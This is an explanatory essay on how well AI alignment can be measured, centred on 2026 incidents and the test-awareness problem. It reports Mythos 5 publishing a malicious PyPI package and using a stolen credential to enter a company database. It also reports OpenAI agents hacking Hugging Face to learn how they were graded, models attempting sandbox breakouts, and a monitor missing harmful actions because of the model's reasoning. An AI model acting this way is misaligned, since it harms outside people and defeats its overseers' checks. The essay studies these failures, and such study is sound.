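Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It tried to publish software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python packages, which required an email address to register. It looked unsuccessfully for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

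In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but by September it had withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

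The researchers found no hidden goals, no cooperation between models and no attempt to escape oversight. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence for the old worry that a machine will pursue its instructions too far than for the worry that it will have secret plans. They are also evidence against the view that good audit scores are enough to establish that a model is aligned, since Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

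Anthropic then built simulated versions of the problem. In one, the model could finish the task only by going outside the permitted systems, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action. In another, they counted the model's attempts to break out of its closed environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
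| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempted breakouts mostly became rarer in newer models, but severely harmful actions show no clear trend, so plotting only one of these measures could suggest either steady progress or none. Ordinary users would probably see such behaviour less often than these percentages suggest, because the auditing model's task was to provoke it.

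Other incidents that summer were similar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment.

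Tests before release sometimes catch alignment problems. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is evidence that alignment was still difficult in practice, and that a company could notice a problem and act on it.

### Low risk, for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. It combines several claims, including that the models could not hide strong abilities and that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The evidence for the second claim includes experience with earlier models, which amounts to a measured trend. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including a sudden change in abilities or tendencies as models grow.

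METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

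This verdict is reassuring about July 2026 but a poor basis for optimism about 2028, because any safety that comes from weak capabilities disappears as models improve. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, reached a similar judgement about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

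### Five per cent or ten

Polls collect the opinions of people who haven't published arguments for their forecasts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

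The question about losing control describes only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so that scenario can't be more probable than all the ways combined. The researchers' answers depended heavily on wording, which suggests few of them had a firm estimate. The survey also predates the audits and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

Individual experts' figures are no easier to compare. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hinton has given 10% over 20 years and, on another occasion, more than 50% with no time frame. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. These people were answering different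 questions, so averaging their numbers would be meaningless.

### Why language was easier to measure

Measured trends were among the best guides to progress in language, although one in speech recognition stalled for a decade. Researchers could cheaply run the same test on every new system, anyone could see a system's mistakes, and no system could detect that it was being tested. Alignment differs on all three points, though more on some than on others.

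Alignment tests are still fairly easy to run, since an auditing model can put every new model through the same scenarios. Jurafsky and Martin tested their models of the *Wall Street Journal* on more of the *Wall Street Journal*, so their test sampled the kind of text the models were meant to predict. Alignment tests instead put a model in an invented situation, and Anthropic says making them representative of real use is an open research problem. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

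Rare failures also matter more in alignment than in translation, where a program that badly mangles one sentence in a million is excellent. RohanS (2026) argues in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* that misalignment could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe even if models do what people intend on the vast majority of requests. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he expects most of the risk to come from models with consistently bad goals.

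If RohanS is right, ordinary testing can't rule the danger out. Suppose a model gets through 150 test runs without a harmful action. A model that fails one run in 50 would do this about 5% of the time, because

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

so the tests show only that the failure rate is probably below 2%. To bring that limit down to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and even those are informative only if the tests resemble real use.

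Small differences in test scores can also be hard to distinguish from random variation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

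Most alignment errors are still visible, but finding them takes more work than seeing that *membled* is the wrong past tense of *mail*. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins but missed some transcripts, and in August it found an incident from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts. One of its automated monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Hubinger thinks people can still understand what models do if they look, but both he and Leike expect this to get harder.

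The biggest difference is that models can recognise a test. A table of word counts gives the same answers in a test as in real use. Leaked questions could inflate a language model's score, but they didn't make it behave well in tests and badly in real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

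A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The same year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement would persist outside the tests.

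Leike considers the effect of test awareness minor. His team found and removed training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the final model was both less aware and better aligned. This is good evidence, but only about one model. By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report listed as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they noticed the test.

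Mythos 5 behaved worse when it thought a situation was fake. In every simulated run with a severely harmful action, it had written either that the environment was a simulation or that the people in it were bots or actors. It was right about the simulated tests, but it also wrongly judged the PyPI situation to be fake. Test awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so researchers can't correct for it by simply lowering every score.

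### Trial and error

Optimists can answer that researchers also solved language without perfect measurement. They tried things, kept what worked and often understood the reasons later, if at all. The same approach has already fixed several alignment failures. When Anthropic continued training from a midpoint of Mythos 5's run with a wider range of alignment tasks, the model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale where 1 is best. The released model, which was trained on fewer such tasks, scored 4.1.

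Models can now do some alignment research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations, and improved the scores on all ten without making the models less capable.

This reply is strong for failures that developers can measure. But Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better or only taught them to do well on benchmarks. A commenter on Leike's essay raised a related worry about automated research. Human research groups catch each other's mistakes because they make different ones, while copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

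Trial and error also requires errors that people can notice and survive. The incidents of 2026 met both conditions, and Anthropic calls them valuable warning shots. Hubinger wants to create more chances to learn from errors by deliberately building models with a known fault and checking which methods find and remove it. He also favours examining the networks' internals, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned without getting better at hiding what it is thinking.

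### Two missing premises

Scale's success with language doesn't establish that scale will also solve alignment, though some people infer that it will. For language, every page of text supplied the right answers. Nobody has shown that developers have an equally reliable signal for good behaviour, including in situations where people can't judge the result or the model knows it is being watched. Larger models do understand better what people want, which weakens the old argument from the complexity of human values, but Mythos 5 misbehaved even though it understood its instructions well enough. Anthropic blames this partly on the training tasks it left out, which is a problem of method rather than size.

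The opposite inference is that because scale gave models abilities nobody designed, it will also give them goals nobody designed. This assumes that training creates lasting goals of the model's own and that developers won't find and remove them in time. Text prediction hasn't created such goals so far, and the models that broke into real systems were still trying to finish the exercises they had been given. Long-horizon training may yet create them. To find out early, developers could train small models to run simulated businesses for profit, a setup Hubinger suggests studying, and check whether the models start to protect goals nobody gave them.
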